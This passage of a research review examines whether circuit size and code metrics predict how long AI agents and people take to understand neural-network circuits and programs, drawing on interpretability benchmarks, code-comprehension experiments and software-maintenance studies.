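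1. Read the results of some initial experiments on ten prompts.
2. Propose several hypotheses about what the part does.
3. Choose experiments to tell them apart. The agent could see which words a head attends to, translate a part's output directly into predictions of the next word, or replace the output with one from a different prompt.
4. Read the results and repeat, or give a final answer.

Claude then grouped the parts by function, and another language model, GPT-5, matched the explanations with the published ones. The six circuits had between 8 and 64 parts. Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, with an average of 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per part.

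The extra rounds did not clearly improve the agent's explanations. The researchers also gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results for each part and asked for an explanation in a single pass. This simpler system matched the published explanations about as well as the agent did. The number of tool calls the agent made therefore doesn't show how many it needed to understand a part. It may have reached its answer early and used the remaining calls to confirm it, or it may have stopped while still wrong.

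Another explanation is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked about the indirect-object circuit without giving any experimental results, Claude listed the circuit's heads and what they do. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, though, and neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly. Claude did not recognise a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but it often guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

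To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Both systems did much worse on the indirect-object circuit once α rose above 0.7, so they were not working from memory alone. At lower levels of noise they lost little accuracy. Claude may have averaged out the noise across prompts, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. For example, if a head gives 80% of its attention to one name and 2% to another word, and the shuffling exchanges the two, then with α at 0.7 the name appears to get 25% and the other word 57%. This would mislead a reader who saw only one prompt, but if the shuffling favours a different word each time, the name still stands out across several prompts.

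The published explanations were also an imperfect answer key. One head in the language model Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The explanation of the box-tracking circuit gave 40 heads the same role, fetching the right object, but the share of examples in which a head attended most to that object ranged from 2% to 90%. An agent that accurately described the least typical heads would score lower as a result.

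### Swapping parts with the same role

The researchers therefore devised a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they separately exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and the weights that determine what it copies from there (OV). They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The distance between the heads is the average over the two exchanges:

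distance = ½ (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV).

A good grouping puts heads at a short distance from each other in the same group. The *silhouette score* measures this. If *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, the head's score is

(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*).

A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.67. A head scores below zero if it is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the six circuits.

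| Circuit | Heads | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 8 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 14 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | 27 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking, Llama-7B | 64 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

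The published groups always scored higher than random ones. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also agreed more closely with the published groups, which suggests that the test detects real similarities in function. But even the published groups scored far below 1. Heads in different layers may do the same job on differently arranged inputs, so swapping them would still do damage.

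The test also doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. An agent could group the right heads together and describe their function wrongly without losing points. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs.

### Eighty-four planted circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided both memorised answers and doubtful answer keys by using transformers that contain known algorithms. Each transformer began as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformers can do. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping the planted circuit. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 parts in total.

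One circuit calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP marks each x, and an attention head then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one.

The agent, called HyVE, was told which parts belonged to the circuit and given a few example inputs and outputs. It observed each part, proposed a hypothesis and wrote code to test it. If the test refuted the hypothesis, the agent tried another, up to a limit of three. For the MLP in the example, one agent replaced its output for an x with its output for another letter. The model then behaved almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, which supported the hypothesis that the MLP detects x.

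At the end, the agent gave each part one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a part that detects a property of a token, and described the whole circuit's task. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models.

| Language model | Role tags correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Tokens per circuit |
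|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 230,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 450,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 160,000 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 240,000 |

The accuracy of the role tags is less impressive than it looks because three of the tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. Someone who always chose the most common tag for each type would get 104 of the 163 parts right, or 64%. Qwen, the weakest model, barely exceeded this.

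The agents' hypotheses usually followed from what they had observed. In a sample of 17 parts, one of the researchers rated from 0 to 2 how well the observations supported the hypotheses, and the three commercial models each averaged 1.94. Most failures came in validation, where some of the planned experiments could not properly test the hypothesis. For example, one plan for the averaging head was to ablate it and check whether the output got worse. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all earlier positions or mainly to the x's. One of the agents' descriptions of this head wrongly said that it favours the x's.

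Other experiments were well designed but never produced a result. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or the software tools. Such errors use up tokens and rounds but have little to do with how hard the circuit is to understand. If the newer models now available make fewer coding errors than these four, the same circuits will appear easier, so a study that compares circuits has to use one version of the agent throughout.

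The agents could also identify some tasks without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model as HyVE but didn't follow HyVE's fixed procedure. It got as many tasks right as HyVE. But it changed the model's activations to test an explanation in only 15 cases, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. To measure what an agent learned from the circuit, researchers would have to subtract the score it gets from the examples alone.

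### Do larger circuits take agents longer?

The total number of tool calls almost certainly rises with circuit size, because both agents are designed to study the parts one by one. At an average of 14.2 calls per part, a circuit with 8 heads would take about 114 calls and one with 64 would take about 909. To test whether circuit size measures difficulty, we would need to know whether each part takes more calls in a larger circuit, and we can't tell that from the overall average.

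We can use the swap test to check roughly whether the agent's success, rather than its effort, varies with circuit size. Across the five circuits in the table, Spearman's rank correlation between number of heads and the agent's silhouette score is −0.4, so the agent did somewhat worse on larger circuits. But with only five circuits, chance alone would produce a correlation that low or lower about a quarter of the time. The decline also disappears without the box-tracking circuit, which belongs to by far the largest model.

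Khan and colleagues' benchmark is better suited to the question because it has many circuits of the same kind. They recorded how many parts each agent explained on its first, second or third hypothesis, and how many it left unresolved. These records are close to a measure of study time, and they include the unfinished cases. They published a comparison of language models, but the same records could be grouped by circuit. The circuits vary little in size, with 1 to 10 parts and an average of 1.94. A structural measure would also have to predict more than whether an agent accepts a hypothesis, because agents sometimes accept wrong ones.

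A case study on an ordinary language model suggests that a circuit's redundancy, as well as its size, may affect how long it takes to explain. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B that are involved in adding three numbers. One attention head carries the second number to the end of the prompt. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the agent explained it correctly with its first hypothesis. Another head carries the third number, but only as a backup. Removing it alone had no effect, so the agent rejected its first hypothesis. It found the correct explanation on its second try by removing the head together with two others that do the same job.

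A measure of circuit size counts each head as one part, but explaining the backup head took an extra round. These two heads are only an illustration. A larger test could measure how much other parts compensate when a part is ablated, then compare the number of rounds for parts with and without backups.

### Is what is easy for an agent easy for a person?

The ranking of circuits by difficulty may depend on which agent reads them. HyVE identified the most tasks among the planted circuits when it used Gemini, but on the ten parts of Llama it gave only 1 correct description with Gemini, compared with 8 with Claude and 6 with GPT-5.4. Gemini often attributed the answer to a part because the part's output resembled the answer, although removing some of these parts made no difference. If agents disagree this much, at least some of them must be poor predictors of what people find difficult.

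The evidence on people is indirect because neither of the circuit studies timed people on the circuits it gave to agents. The studies therefore can't show whether people and agents find the same circuits difficult. For single features, Paulo and Belrose found that the best language models did well on roughly the same features as human readers. For whole programs, the 2026 comparison of people and agents found a difference in difficulty that was large for people but only slight for agents. Explaining a circuit falls somewhere between these two tasks.

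People and AI agents probably differ in which circuits they find easier to explain. An agent can read the results of hundreds of experiments without tiring, which should make large circuits with simple parts relatively easy for it. A person who has explained one averaging head will recognise the next one quickly, whereas HyVE studies each circuit as if it were the first, so people should gain more from circuits that repeat a pattern. A direct test would give people and agents the same planted circuits, tools and final test, then compare how the circuits rank for each group.

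Agreement on planted circuits might not carry over to ordinary networks, because people wrote the planted algorithms as programs, and networks can learn methods that nobody expected, as the modular-addition network did. An agent whose training data includes the published solution might recognise that method within a few tool calls, and its record would make the network look as if it had always been easy to explain.

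## Do code metrics predict how fast programmers understand code?

Software engineers have also tried for decades to predict from a program's structure how long someone will take to understand it, and they have tested their measures on far more people than interpretability researchers have. Code is in some ways an easier case than a trained network, because a person wrote it, divided it into parts and named them.

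### Three scores for one function

The invented Python function below counts the items in paid orders that cost more than some limit, and returns at most 100.

```
def count_items(orders, limit):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.paid:
            for item in order.items:
                if item.price > limit:
                    total = total + 1
    if total > 100:
        total = 100
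    return total
```

The simplest measure is the number of *lines of code*, which is 10 here. *Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through the code. In ordinary code, it equals one plus the number of decision points, which are places where the program can go two ways, such as an "if" or a loop.

This count is the same whether the decisions follow one another or sit inside one another. The software company SonarSource designed *Cognitive Complexity* to give nested decisions a higher score. It adds one for each decision point, plus one for every loop or condition that contains that point.

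| Part of the function | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| Loop over orders | 1 | 1 |
| Is the order paid? | 1 | 2 |
| Loop over items | 1 | 3 |
| Is the price above the limit? | 1 | 4 |
| Is the total above 100? | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

If the same five decisions came one after another, the cyclomatic complexity would still be 6, but the Cognitive Complexity would fall to 5. Cognitive Complexity gives nesting extra weight on the assumption that someone reading the innermost line has to keep all the surrounding conditions in mind.

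An older measure, *Halstead volume*, resembles description length. It is N × log₂ η, where N is the total number of operators and operands in the code and η is the number of different ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure* (Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues, 2022) cites an interpretation of it as the number of bits needed to specify the program. Code with 40 symbols, drawn from 16 different ones, has a volume of 40 × log₂ 16 = 160 bits.

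Replacing every name in the function with a different single letter would leave all four measures unchanged.

### Testing 121 metrics on 50 methods

For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues asked 46 people to read Java code and collected 324 evaluations. Scalabrino and colleagues later extended the study, under the same main title, to 63 people and 444 evaluations. Thirteen of the 63 were professional developers, and the rest were students, mostly undergraduates.

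The researchers took 50 methods (Java's word for functions) from ten well-known open-source programs. Each was between about 30 and 70 lines long, and the selection procedure made them as different from each other as possible on the metrics. Each participant received eight methods at random and could look at related code or search the web. The study measured three things:

1. *Perceived understanding* was whether the participant clicked "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method".
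2. *Time* was the number of seconds before a participant clicked "I understood the method".
3. *Actual understanding* was the share of correct answers to three questions, which appeared once the method was out of sight. One question asked what a name meant, one what a call to another part of the program did, and one why the method used some external component. Anyone who had given up scored zero.

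A further score combined the last two:

timed understanding = actual understanding × (1 − time / longest time).

A participant who read a method for 60 seconds and then answered two of the three questions correctly would score 2/3 × (1 − 60/240) = 0.5 if the slowest reader of that method took 240 seconds.

Of the 121 metrics, 105 described the code, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume. Another 11 described its documentation, and 5 concerned the reader's experience or the popularity of the external code the method used. After dropping near-duplicates, the researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how each of the remaining 73 metrics correlated with each outcome. When there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs of observations that have the same order on both measures, minus the share that have opposite orders.

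| Outcome | Strongest correlation (τ) | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | −0.13 and 0.13 | Length of the longest line; reader's years of Java |
| Time | 0.11 | Variation in conditions from line to line |
| Actual understanding | −0.16 | Textual coherence of the code |
| Timed understanding | −0.16 | Variation in conditions from line to line |

A τ of 0.11 means ordering about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The correlation with textual coherence had the wrong sign, with readers understanding more coherent code slightly less well. Ten metrics had a correlation with time above 0.1 in the 2017 data, but only one did with more data, which suggests that several of the earlier correlations were due to chance. Scalabrino and colleagues conclude that no single metric captures how understandable code is.

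Part of the failure may come from how they measured time. They recorded no time for the 31% of evaluations in which the reader gave up, so the hardest readings are missing from the timing data. In the other evaluations, the clock stopped when participants thought they had understood the method. In about 20% of all evaluations, or nearly three in ten of those in which participants said they had understood, they got at least two of the three questions wrong. The times from these evaluations cannot count as study times, because the participants would not have passed a reasonable test.

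Another possible explanation is that each metric captures a little and a combination would capture more. Asher Trockman and colleagues tried this in 2018 with the original data. They found small but significant relationships between features of the code and understanding, and built a model to separate evaluations in which readers had understood the code from those in which they had not. Scalabrino and colleagues give its *AUC* as 0.64, which means the model scores a random successful evaluation above a random unsuccessful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

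With the larger data set, Scalabrino and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.72, but their best model still misclassified a third of the evaluations. Time was much harder to predict. The best correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.18, and the predictions were off by about two minutes on average, when the average reading took 143 seconds.

### Better results from average times

The most favourable evidence for a code metric comes from Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. They searched for experiments on how well people understand code and found ten with usable data, including the one by Scalabrino and colleagues. Together these had 427 code snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. For each experiment, they averaged the results for each snippet and correlated the averages with the snippets' Cognitive Complexity scores. They then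 combined the correlations from all ten experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer to understand more complex code and found it harder, but they answered almost as many questions correctly. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for the difficulty by spending more time. The same pattern appeared in the timed experiments with rule lists when participants put accuracy first.

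A correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a τ of about 0.36, or about 68% of pairs in the right order, far better than the 55% for the best metric in the 121-metric study. Averaging explains at least part of the gap, because Scalabrino and colleagues correlated their metrics with individual evaluations rather than averages. If differences between snippets account for 20% of the variation in individual times, a metric that has a correlation of 0.6 with a snippet's true difficulty would have a correlation of only 0.6 × √0.2, or 0.27, with individual times. Averaging the times of nine readers for each snippet would cancel much of the variation between people and raise the same metric's correlation to about 0.50.

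A metric can therefore be fairly good at ranking code by average reading time but nearly useless for predicting how long one person will take to read a given piece. The average matters more for choosing between two network designs, while planning a week of work on one network requires the individual prediction.

The combined figure also covers different kinds of task. In four of the nine timed experiments, people had to calculate what the code would output, which is closer to running a procedure by hand than to explaining it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe an exam study by Nadia Kasto and Jacqueline Whalley, in which cyclomatic complexity and nesting correlated with students' results on questions about a program's output. Neither metric correlated with their results when they had to explain in plain English what the code did. The exam programs were short, so there may have been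 too little variation to detect a relationship. Still, researchers who want explanations of a network should not rely on a metric that has been shown to work only for calculation tasks.

Most of the snippets were also simple. SonarSource's checking tool flags a function as too complex when its Cognitive Complexity exceeds 15, and only two of the ten experiments included any code above that level. The function with the nested loops scores 11, so it would have been among the more complex examples in most of the experiments.

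Lavazza and colleagues asked whether the extra weight for nesting improves on older measures. They reused the data from the ten experiments and built two kinds of statistical model, one with Cognitive Complexity and one with only traditional measures such as lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume. They found that Cognitive Complexity correlates with understanding about as well as the traditional measures do, and that adding it barely changed the models' accuracy.

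So a measure can correlate well with reading time without adding any information beyond a line count. Muñoz Barón and colleagues could not have discovered this because they tested only one metric. A new measure for networks might likewise add nothing beyond model size, and this would go unnoticed if nobody compared the two.

### Choosing the easier of two snippets

Predicting which of two snippets people will find easier seems to work much better than scoring one snippet alone. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro compared the two tasks in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), using the 50 methods from the 121-metric study and 100 shorter snippets that 121 students had rated for readability. They tested ten kinds of model on each task, from simple statistical classifiers to two language models.

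The table shows how well a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted actual understanding, averaged over readers. The score is a weighted F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions. The last column shows the model's improvement over simple guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Task | Best simple guess | Random forest | Share of possible gain |
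|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how well readers understand one method | 0.629 | 0.645 | 4% |
| Predict which of two methods they understand better | 0.440 | 0.841 | 72% |

De Silva and colleagues instead report each gain as a percentage of the baseline, which gives 2% for scoring single snippets and 91% for comparing them. This calculation favours comparison, whose lower baseline leaves more room for improvement, but the advantage is large either way. Across all the outcomes they tested, 96.8% of the models that compared snippets did better than simple guessing, against 48% of those that scored one snippet at a time.

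One reason is that a comparison needs only the direction of a difference. Suppose one reader takes 60 seconds on a first snippet and 90 on a second, while a slower reader takes 200 and 300. A model that predicts times has to account for the gap between 60 and 200 seconds on the same snippet, while a model that compares snippets only has to learn that both readers finish the first one sooner. Averaging across readers also helps. When De Silva and colleagues predicted the judgements of individual readers instead, the random forest's score for actual understanding was 0.598, against 0.343 for guessing. The simpler models often did worse than guessing on other outcomes.

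The results may be too optimistic. The researchers formed 2,500 ordered pairs from 50 methods, which must include each method paired with itself, since 50 × 50 = 2,500. They tested the models on held-out methods, about five at a time. Five methods make 25 ordered pairs, 5 of which pair a method with itself, so a model could get credit for those just by detecting that the two methods are identical. The 2,500 pairs also contain much less information than 2,500 separate observations, because they all come from the same 50 methods.

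De Silva and colleagues left out time. Individual times ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds, and the researchers expected time to be the hardest outcome to predict. Their work supports comparing snippets by how well people understand them, but it doesn't show whether a model could pick the snippet people understand faster.

The two language models had no training on the task and did much worse than the other models. They were better at recognising code that looks clear than at spotting code that misleads readers. In some pairs of methods, readers more often thought they had understood one method but were also more often wrong about it. When asked which method was more understandable, the language models disagreed with the readers' test results in roughly two thirds to three quarters of these pairs. Interpretability research often uses language models to judge how clear an explanation is, and those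 judgments may have the same problem.

### Language models as readers of code

In 2026, several groups tested whether code metrics designed for human readers also predict language models' mistakes. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) sorts functions into three bands using measures such as cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume. In a manual check of whether the models understood what the functions do, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell from 100% in the simplest band to 75% in the most complex, and a Llama model's fell from 90% to 60%. Both are older models, and newer ones would probably do better on the same functions.

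Other tasks show a similar trend. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), language models translated Python programs into TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system behaves. Their translations were less likely to run when the program had more branches, deeper loops or more variables. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) had models write post-conditions, which state what must be true after a function finishes. Tasks with a cyclomatic complexity above 5 were often difficult, and one of them was too hard for every model. But some tasks with a complexity of 5 or less were also too hard for many of the models.

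*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion. Traditional metrics of size, branching and syntax had an AUC of only 0.63 when predicting whether a language model would judge a program's output correctly. This result is more consistent with the drop in accuracy between bands than it seems. Even if half of all functions came from the simplest band and half from the most complex, DeepSeek's accuracy figures would correspond to an AUC of about 0.79. Most code lies between those extremes, where functions differ less on the metrics.

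Other models, trained in the same paper to predict when the language models would succeed, reached 0.86. The mistakes were therefore fairly predictable, but not from the measures that software engineers had designed for people. Researchers who want to know how hard a network will be for an AI agent to understand may do better by fitting a measure to that agent's past successes and failures than by using one designed for people. They would probably have to refit it for each new agent.

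### Experience and names

Some of the difficulty that code metrics miss depends on the reader. Scalabrino and colleagues measured how much the time to understand code varied between people reading the same method, and between methods read by the same person. The average variance was 34,294 between people and 26,109 between methods, or standard deviations of about 185 and 162 seconds. The researchers conclude that understanding depends slightly more on the developer than on the code.

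We can't calculate the exact share of each from these figures, because both variances also include chance events, such as an interruption, and lucky matches between a reader and a method. If this shared part were 20,000, differences between readers would account for about 14,300 of the variance and differences between methods for only about 6,100. If it were zero, the two would be proportionally much closer, at 34,294 and 26,109.

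Years of experience explain little of the difference between readers. Experience with Java had a correlation of only 0.13 with actual understanding and less than 0.1 with the time readers took. Specific knowledge may matter more. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers as they read four of the methods. One method set up a program to work with a particular variety of the database language SQL. Four developers understood it in about two minutes, but the fifth took five minutes because he had never worked with such varieties.

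The quality of names was the only factor that all five developers mentioned. They thought a name as general as `processChar` made a method harder to understand, and that `areTablesIdentifiers` could mislead. But for the method that had most deceived earlier readers, one developer found the names clear and another disliked them.

Impressions of names can be misleading too. In the 121-metric study, people were slightly more likely to say they had understood code with shorter names. But *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (2017), by Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues, reports that 72 professional developers searching for bugs took longer to understand code with shorter names. This is one of the ten experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues reused. It used only six snippets, too few to estimate how large the effect is in general, but a measure based only on branches and loops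 would miss the effect completely.

Good or bad names can make code quicker or slower to read than its structure would suggest, which weakens the correlation between structure and reading time. The units of a trained network have no names, so this source of error disappears. If nothing else changed, structural measures would predict study time better for networks than they do for code.

But the reader of a network has to work out what a name in code would have told them. Someone who sees `item.price > limit` knows at once what the comparison is for. A reader who finds the same comparison among a network's weights has to examine many inputs to discover that one number represents a price. The forced-choice experiments with image networks showed that some units are much harder to interpret than others, yet circuit size counts them all equally. This new source of error is probably larger than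 the one that disappears, because finding out what units represent takes up much of the work of explaining a circuit. The correlations from code are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well circuit size predicts ease of understanding.

Researchers could time people reading the same programs with the original names and with arbitrary letters in their place. If structural metrics predicted reading time less well without the original names, the results from ordinary code would overstate how useful such metrics are for networks.

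## Maintenance and reverse engineering of whole programs

Code snippets are too short to test modularity, which concerns how a large system is divided into parts. Testing it requires whole programs and people who work on them for days or weeks.

### Modules that hide decisions

The classic argument for modular programs is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). People expected modules to let separate teams build a system, keep changes local, and let a reader study the system one module at a time. Parnas argued that these benefits depend on how the designer divides the system into modules.

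His example is a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. The line "red sky tonight" also produces "sky tonight red" and "tonight red sky".

The conventional design has separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, which all work directly on shared tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others. For example, one module stores the lines, and the other modules can read them only by calling it to get a particular character of a particular word. Changing how the computer stores characters would mean rewriting every module in the conventional design, but only the storage module in Parnas's.

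The same difference should affect readers. In the step-by-step design, a reader has to know something about the reading, rotating and sorting modules to understand the printing module, because those modules shape the tables it uses. Parnas thought his own design avoided this, but he called that a "subjective judgment" and did not test it.

Parnas's idea of modularity differs from the one that researchers measure in networks. Almost everything the index program does uses the storage module, so the information-hiding design may have many connections between modules. The normalised cut, which adds up such connections, could rate it as the less modular design, even though a reader needs to know less about the module at the other end of each connection. Parnas also points out that the two designs could produce identical running programs, because they differ in how people divide and describe the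 work. A trained network comes only in its running form, so no measure computed from its weights could detect that kind of difference.

### Four programs built to one specification

Simula Research Laboratory in Norway paid four companies to each build the same web-based system for tracking the laboratory's studies. It chose them after inviting bids from 81 companies, as Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus describe in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*. The four Java programs did the same job but had very different designs. When the laboratory later changed its computer platform, researchers hired six developers to make the same three changes to the programs: two adaptations to the new platform and one new reporting feature. Comparing these programs is the closest counterpart in software to comparing networks of equal performance.

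The figures in the table come from *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012). A *code smell* is a pattern that programmers regard as a sign of bad design, such as a class that does too much. A class is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it. A rank of 1 means the program should be the easiest to maintain.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
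|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,205 | 26,662 | 5,768 | 9,942 |
| Classes | 63 | 162 | 24 | 96 |
| Rank by structural metrics | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Rank by first expert | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank by second expert | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Code smells | 111 | 161 | 44 | 97 |
| Smells per 1,000 lines | 13.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Average hours to make the changes | 84 | 131 | 59 | 63 |

The structural metrics, such as class size and calls between classes, ranked program C last, but developers changed it fastest. Spearman's rank correlation with the hours developers took is −0.2 for the structural metrics, 0.2 and −0.4 for the two experts, and 0.8 for the number of lines. The number of code smells ranks the programs perfectly, but larger programs have more smells. Dividing the number of smells by the number of lines lowers the correlation to −0.2, because program B then looks best. With only four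 programs, chance would produce a perfect ranking 4% of the time and a correlation of at least 0.8 about 17% of the time.

Interviews help to explain the result. The developers found program C messy, with much of its logic in one big class, but easy to learn because it was small. The developer who worked on program B complained about a framework with many layers and logic so spread out that it was hard to find where to make changes. The experts had predicted that small changes to program C might be easy but that nobody could realistically extend it much. The three changes were small or medium-sized, and a major extension might have favoured the better-structured programs.

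Program D is some evidence that good design helps. It was larger than program A, but its developer took 63 hours, compared with an average of 84 for program A, and described it as balanced and understandable. However, program A's two developers took 57 and 110 hours despite similar scores on a test of programming skill. That difference is larger than the one between program D's time and program A's average.

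*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared a wider set of measures on the same programs, including a composite score called the Maintainability Index. The measures gave inconsistent results, and only size and low cohesion were strongly associated with more work. Cohesion is how closely the functions in a class belong together. The cohesion result may depend on how cohesion is defined. On the cohesion measure that Yamashita and Counsell list, program D had the lowest average of the four programs, yet it was one of the quickest to change.

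Maintenance time also differs from study time because it includes writing and testing the changes. Each developer later made the same changes to a different program and took about half as long on average. Much of the time in the first round must therefore have gone into working out how to make the changes, and the developers could reuse those solutions, rather than into understanding a particular program. Yamashita and Counsell excluded the second round for this reason, leaving six observations.

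### Centralised and delegated designs

The better design can depend on the reader. Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004), in *Evaluating the effect of a delegated versus centralized control style*, asked 99 professional consultants and 59 students to change a Java program that came in two versions. In the centralised version, one class contained most of the decision logic and called other classes for simple jobs. The delegated version spread that logic across the classes, as experts in object-oriented design usually recommend.

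Senior consultants took less time with the delegated version. Junior consultants and undergraduates had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralised one. This may be because a reader of the delegated version has to follow a task through several classes, but an experienced programmer can often guess what each class does without opening it.

A structural score gives each version one value, so it cannot rank the versions correctly for both groups. If modular networks have the same effect, they could save interpretability specialists time but slow everyone else down.

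### Holding size fixed

Large programs tend to have more of whatever a metric counts, and they take longer to understand. A metric can therefore predict study time well only because it reflects size, as in these invented figures for six programs.

| Lines of code | Connections between classes | Hours to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 12 |
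| 1,000 | 12 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 12 |

Across all six programs, the number of connections has a correlation of 0.98 with the hours, but the correlation is 0 among the three small programs and among the three large ones. Counting connections therefore doesn't help predict the hours when the program's length is already known.

Real programs rarely fall into groups of equal size, so researchers often calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how a metric relates to time when size stays the same:

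partial correlation = (r_mt − r_ms × r_st) / √((1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_st²)).

Here r_mt is the correlation between metric and time, r_ms between metric and size, and r_st between size and time. If these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09, so despite its 0.6 correlation with time, the metric adds almost nothing to what size already predicts.

In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) studied a large telecommunications program. Several metrics predicted which classes would have faults, as earlier studies had reported, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size. Tahir and Xiao (2021) cite a 2014 study that also found a strong influence of size on most such metrics.

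Lalouche (2017), in a talk on his doctoral thesis, noted that most of the hundreds of proposed metrics correlate with code size, and questioned whether they offer much beyond a line count. In the same year, he and Joseph Gil reported that the more closely a metric correlated with size, the better it predicted outcomes such as bugs. Adjusting the metrics for size tended to remove their predictive power.

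Those results concern faults, but the Norwegian programs provide evidence about time. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues used software to record how long developers spent on each file, then tested how much of the variation in time different information could explain. All the statistical models also accounted for the developer, the program, and whether it was the developer's first or second round.

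| Information about each file | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Counts of 12 code smells | 36% |
| Size | 38% |
| Size and smells | 42% |
| Size and number of changes made | 58% |
| Size, number of changes made and smells | 58% |

File size alone did slightly better than all 12 smells together. The smell most clearly linked to extra time was Feature Envy, in which a function uses another class's data more than its own. Its estimated effect on the logarithm of time fell from 0.72 to 0.37 when the researchers controlled for file size, and to 0.02 when they also controlled for the number of changes.

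The last step, adjusting for the number of changes, may remove too much of the smells' effect. Nobody knows that number before the work starts, and bad design could force a developer to make more changes. Adjusting only for size is a fairer test of the smells, and they then explain another 4 percentage points of the variation.

*Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* (Evanco, 2003) raises a similar objection to adjusting for size itself. A confounder has to come causally before the metric, but a class does not acquire its size before its connections. Connections require code, so having many of them may make a design larger. Adjusting for size would then hide part of the harm the connections do.

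How much this objection matters depends on what the metric is for. Someone who wants to redesign a system needs to know whether removing connections would save time, even if only by making the system smaller. The line count is enough for someone who only wants to predict study time, if it predicts equally well. Researchers who train sparse networks have the first aim, and those who compare finished networks have the second, so they may need to analyze the same data differently.

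### Readers without names or documentation

The developers who changed the four Norwegian programs had the source code, including the names its programmers had chosen. A person studying a trained network has neither names nor documentation, and is more like someone studying an *obfuscated* program. Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing what it does, usually to protect it from tampering.

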